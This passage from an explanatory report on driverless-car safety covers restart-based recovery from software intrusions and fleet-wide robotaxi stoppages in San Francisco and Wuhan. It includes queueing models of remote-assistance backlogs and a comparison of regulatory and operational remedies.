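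California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise attributed the suspension partly to this omission. On 7 November the company filed a recall for the software that could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still, according to NHTSA. The chief executive resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors, its majority owner, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

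### Restarting from trusted software

Restarting a computer can clear a temporary fault. It can also remove an intruder whose code exists only in working memory, provided the computer reloads its software from a copy the intruder cannot change. Some systems restart at regular intervals in case an intrusion has gone undetected. A separate hardware timer triggers each restart, so compromised software cannot postpone it.

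Like BFT++, the backup system described earlier, this method relies on the vehicle's momentum. The time before the vehicle could leave its safe limits has to exceed the time needed to restart and regain control. Because the intruder may act for a while before the restart begins, the full condition is:

T_exit > T_run + T_restart + T_regain

T_exit is how long the vehicle can follow harmful commands and still recover in time. T_run is how long the intruder can act before the restart begins. The other two terms are the time to restart and the time until the trusted software is steering and braking correctly again.

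Steering leaves very little time. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. Suppose an intruder steers it sideways at 3 m/s² and the trusted software later corrects just as hard. The car moves as far sideways during the correction as it did before, so it stays in the lane only if:

3t² < 0.85

This gives a T_exit of 0.53 seconds. If the computer takes 0.2 seconds to restart and another 0.1 to regain control, it has to restart after no more than 0.23 seconds of normal operation. The car would then be without proper control more than half the time.

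A longer outage also requires a much larger gap to the car ahead. In the RSS example with both cars at 20 metres per second, an extra 2 seconds without control would raise the safe distance from 40.4 to 109.4 metres. A large driving computer may take more than 2 seconds to start. In most cases, a separate backup controller should therefore stop the car before the main computer restarts. A stationary car with its parking brake on allows plenty of time for the restart, as long as the intruder cannot release the brake.

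Nigam and Talcott's proofs of recovery could help engineers put a limit on T_regain, but they do not cover the time a computer takes to restart.

Researchers have tested restarts on vehicle parts and small machines. In *FIRED*, Arroyo, Kobayashi and colleagues (2017) repeatedly reset a car's engine controller and a quadcopter's flight controller. In *Guaranteed Physical Security with Restart-Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018) used a laboratory helicopter with three degrees of freedom and a simulated warehouse heating and cooling system. Both studies support the basic idea, but neither restarted the steering and braking computers of a full-size car in traffic. Engine control is a much easier case than steering because the engine keeps turning while its controller restarts.

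A restart leaves the vulnerability in place because the trusted copy contains it too. If a computer runs for 10 seconds between restarts and an intruder needs 2 seconds to break in again, the intruder would control it for 8 of every 10 seconds of operation. Someone who can crash the computer at will could also keep it restarting indefinitely. *FIRED* changes the software's internal arrangement at each reset, so an attack that worked before may fail the next time.

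Restarts do not help against a forged satellite signal or a stolen password, because neither depends on altered software in the car. They can also erase evidence of how an intruder got in, so the car should save its records to protected storage before restarting. If the intruder could get in the same way again, the car should stay parked until its maker has blocked that access.

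## When a whole fleet stops at once

A robotaxi that stops in its lane because its software cannot determine what to do usually delays only a few drivers. If a hundred stop at the same time, they can block a city's main roads and the detours drivers would use to get around a single stopped car.

The harm grows quickly with the number of stalled cars. Suppose a city centre has 2,000 stretches of street, and an ambulance has to drive along 20 of them. A single stalled car has a 1% chance of being on the ambulance's route. If 100 cars stall on different stretches, the chance that at least one is on the route is about 64%. Each of those cars, judged individually, may still have reached an acceptable minimal risk condition.

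### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, as Fortune (2025) reported. The outage also knocked out traffic signals and cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo was operating about 1,000 robotaxis in the city.

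Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant that it should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early on and that they had worked in smaller outages. That Saturday, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. The cars stood still while they waited, some in the middle of junctions, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

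Waymo suspended its service that evening. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. In its account, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention the cellular outages.

In January 2026, Waymo still had not disclosed how many cars had stalled, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Figures emerged at a hearing of city supervisors on 2 March:

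| Effect of the blackout | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Stops lasting two minutes or more | Nearly 1,600 |
| Cars that people had to retrieve manually | At least 63 |
| Cars that directly hindered emergency services | At least 3 |
| Delay to one ambulance | 40 minutes |
| Time one emergency dispatcher spent on hold with Waymo | 53 minutes |

The number of stops comes from Waymo's data, which Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Other accounts of the hearing refer to more than 1,500 stalled cars, but Waymo had only about 1,000 in the city, so some cars probably stopped more than once. The stops lasted more than 50 hours in total.

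SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo's cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo apologised at the hearing but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

The company has since given its cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also says it has improved staffing for major incidents and trained its emergency hotline staff. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company's representative could not say how many extra staff it had hired.

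### How a backlog grows

A support centre that copes well every day can fail within minutes. Suppose 1,000 cars share 20 assistants, who can handle 60 requests an hour each and 1,200 in total. On a normal day, each car needs help once an hour. If the requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about 6 seconds.

In a blackout, each car asks six times an hour. That makes 6,000 requests an hour, so the backlog starts to grow at a rate of 4,800 an hour. The growth then slows, because a car that is waiting for an answer cannot reach another dark signal. If B cars are waiting, only 1,000 − B can send new requests:

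dB/dt = 6(1,000 − B) − 1,200

About 500 cars are waiting after 10 minutes, and about 760 after half an hour. The backlog levels off at 800, when the 200 cars still driving send requests as fast as the staff can answer them. Each car then waits 40 minutes for an answer, drives for an average of 10 minutes and stops again.

Some cars would stay stopped after the power returned. Even if the cars went back to one request an hour each, the staff would need more than an hour and a half to clear the backlog. The software could shorten that time by cancelling requests about signals that were working again.

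Waymo's roughly 70 assistants serve about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, compared with one for every 50 in the example. But outsiders cannot calculate their spare capacity because Waymo does not disclose how often the assistants step in.

### The Wuhan stoppage

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, had more than 1,000 cars in the Chinese city of Wuhan by late 2024. On 31 March 2026, many of them stopped in the middle of roads, starting at 8:57 p.m. according to Caixin Global (2026). The Express Tribune (2026) attributes the widely repeated figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video, not to the official police statement. A later Chinese article, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100.

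Some cars stopped on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. One passenger's screen said staff would arrive in five minutes, but ten minutes later nobody had come. When he pressed the emergency button, an agent answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and let him get out, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Another passenger said that the system kept cutting off his emergency calls and that he rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

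Police said nobody was injured. Caixin Global reports minor collisions, and *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of cars hit from behind.

The police's preliminary finding was a "system failure", which could mean anything from a software crash to a broken network connection. Two days after the stoppage, experts cited by Internet Info Agency (2026) thought lost communication links were the likely cause. By July, 凤凰网科技 reported as fact that the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a programmed stop on the spot.

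That explanation fits what the agent told the passenger, but it is not an official finding, and the agent may have been guessing. If every car depended on the same cloud platform, a complete loss of contact should have stopped all those in service, not just about 100 from a fleet of more than 1,000. The fault may have affected only part of the system, or many cars may have been parked at the time. 金融科技日报 reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

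Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on 1 April. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that China later stopped issuing new robotaxi permits but had lifted that suspension by late July. On 3 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could book rides again in three districts.

The return was limited. In one of those districts, users trying to book a ride waited a long time without getting a car. In late November, 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reported that Baidu was still running road tests in another of the districts to prepare for a phased return of commercial service.

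### The fireworks jam of July 2026

A fleet can also get stuck when its software and network are working. KQED (2026) reported that on 4 July 2026, more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the only parking area for San Francisco's fireworks show and blocked it for hours. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reports that dozens stalled in the traffic after the show. Several ran out of charge, and some needed towing. Heavy traffic and unplanned road closures contributed, according to ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026).

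A single traffic jam can drain the batteries of many cars, even if their reserves are large enough for an ordinary day. Suppose a car heads for its charger with 6 kilowatt-hours left and needs 3 for the journey. If its computers and air conditioning use 2 kilowatts while it stands still, it can wait for an hour and a half and still reach the charger. In a three-hour jam, every car with that reserve would run out and block the cars behind it.

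After the jam, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, wrote to California's transportation secretary that "regulating for typical conditions is no longer enough" because the vehicles also have to perform reliably in extraordinary ones. The jam supports his point, since traffic after a fireworks show is much easier to foresee than a substation fire.

### China's standard on local control

China's mandatory standard GB 44721-2026, published in July 2026, addresses the kind of failure that press reports describe in Wuhan. The draft submitted for approval was completed on 16 June. According to 凤凰网科技's July article, that draft required a driving system to carry out a reasonable control strategy by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, instead of leaving the problem to remote staff.

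TechNode reports that the final text is public and covers remote assistance, but its summary does not mention the local-control clause. The June draft is good evidence of what the standard was meant to require, but the final wording could differ. The earlier 2024 standard was voluntary. Yicai Global's *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* reports that the new one requires manufacturers to submit safety documents to regulators before they launch a model.

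The phrase "reasonable control strategy" leaves a lot of room for interpretation, so a manufacturer could argue that stopping in the lane is reasonable. The voluntary standard, *GB/T 44721-2024* (2024), already used similar wording for several situations. Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) points out that an earlier draft of the new standard used words such as "reasonable" and "sufficient" without defining them, which gives the approving authorities considerable discretion.

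That draft was more specific about a user who fails to take over. It required the vehicle to be able to change lanes and reach a place to stop without obstructing traffic. A similar rule for lost connections would be a much better safeguard against a repeat of Wuhan.

Even a clear rule for each vehicle would not determine how a whole fleet behaves. On a test track, an inspector can cut one car's connection and check that it drives to a lay-by. But if 100 cars on a ring road lost their connections at once, they might all head for the same few lay-bys, and most would find them full.

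### Comparing the remedies

The queue example can be used to compare remedies. If N is the number of cars in the area, c is the number of requests the staff can handle per hour, and q is the number each moving car sends per hour, then:

cars waiting = N − c / q

waiting time = N / c − 1 / q

These formulas apply once the backlog has levelled off. If the staff can handle every request, there is no lasting backlog.

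| Change | Cars waiting | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 40 minutes |
| Twice as many staff | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Half the cars leave the area | 300 | 15 minutes |
| Software resolves two-thirds of the requests | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Twice as many staff, and half the cars leave | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Software resolves 90% of the requests | Almost none | Seconds |

**Reserve staff** help, but the company would need 100 assistants instead of 20 just to keep pace with requests. Most would have little to do on an ordinary day. They would also have to start within minutes, since half the cars are waiting after 10 minutes. Waymo says it can add assistants as demand rises, but that did not prevent the backlog in December.

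Some Chinese cities set minimum staffing levels. Shanghai's October 2026 rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per vehicle by default, or one for every three with approval, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial reference list. With one officer for every three vehicles, a fleet of 1,000 would need 334 officers. The ratio is not directly comparable with Waymo's because these officers supervise vehicles rather than just answer occasional requests. Staffing at this level would provide far more spare capacity in an emergency, but at a much higher cost.

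**Fleet-level coordination** means managing the cars as a group. An operator could stop sending cars into a blacked-out area and bring out the cars already there in a sensible order. Stanford CIS observes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, and that a system that treats each car separately may have difficulty clearing such a jam. If ten cars are stuck in a line, answering the front car's request first can free the rest, because the cars behind it can't move until it does.

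Coordination usually depends on the same network and cloud platform that may have failed. The cars therefore need to store instructions, such as which streets to keep clear, for when they lose contact.

Staggered responses can prevent a brief fault from stopping the whole fleet. Suppose the cloud connection fails for three minutes. If every car is set to park after one minute without contact, the whole fleet starts to park. If each car instead picks a random delay of between one and ten minutes, only about 22% start to park before the connection returns. The delay is acceptable only if the cars can drive safely without the connection, and a car with failing brakes should not delay parking. In a long blackout, staggering would not reduce the total number of requests, so the backlog would still form.

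**Access for emergency services** limits the harm once cars have stopped. San Francisco's fire department told the hearing that its crews cannot always reach Waymo by phone, and that remote staff sometimes cannot move a car. Waymo acknowledged that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its emergency hotline. The hotline thus failed along with the system it was meant to back up. Separate staff and phone lines would make such a common-cause failure less likely.

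A California law, AB 1777, gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. The city also wants its "avoid the area" notices to go directly to Waymo's software, which would keep cars away without a phone call. Waymo would not commit to this at the hearing. Keeping cars out is better than removing them afterwards, but the notices would need authentication, because a forged one could close part of the city to the fleet.

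Shanghai's rules also require operators to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes. That is realistic for one car but much harder for 100. If clearing each car takes 30 minutes, an operator would need 25 crews to clear all 100 in two hours, even with no travel time.

### Fewer requests and more independent decisions

Letting the software decide more on its own is the most effective single change in the table, but it removes a human check. Suppose the 1,000 cars could cross 6,000 dark junctions an hour without asking for help, and the software made a dangerous choice at 1 in 10,000 of them. That would be one dangerous choice every 100 minutes. If assistants reviewed every crossing and caught 90% of these mistakes, there would be one about every 17 hours. But 20 assistants can review only 1,200 crossings an hour, so most of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

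A reasonable compromise is for the software to refer only its most doubtful cases. Suppose it refers 10% of the junctions, and these include 80% of its potential mistakes. The staff then receive 600 requests an hour, half of what they can handle, so no backlog forms. A dangerous choice gets through about once every six hours.

This approach works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. Tests by Advani and colleagues showed that this is difficult. An error in the rule that lets a car decide alone would also affect every car that used the rule. Remote staff can make mistakes too, as the school bus error in Austin showed.

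There is a strong case for letting cars decide for themselves at an ordinary dark signal, because traffic law provides a simple rule and Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 such signals during the blackout without incident. The case is weaker when a police officer is directing traffic, as happened at some junctions that day. That situation led to one of Waymo's November recalls. A car that treated every dark signal as a four-way stop might drive on when an officer was telling it to wait. The software should refer junctions with an officer to remote staff, or avoid them where it can.
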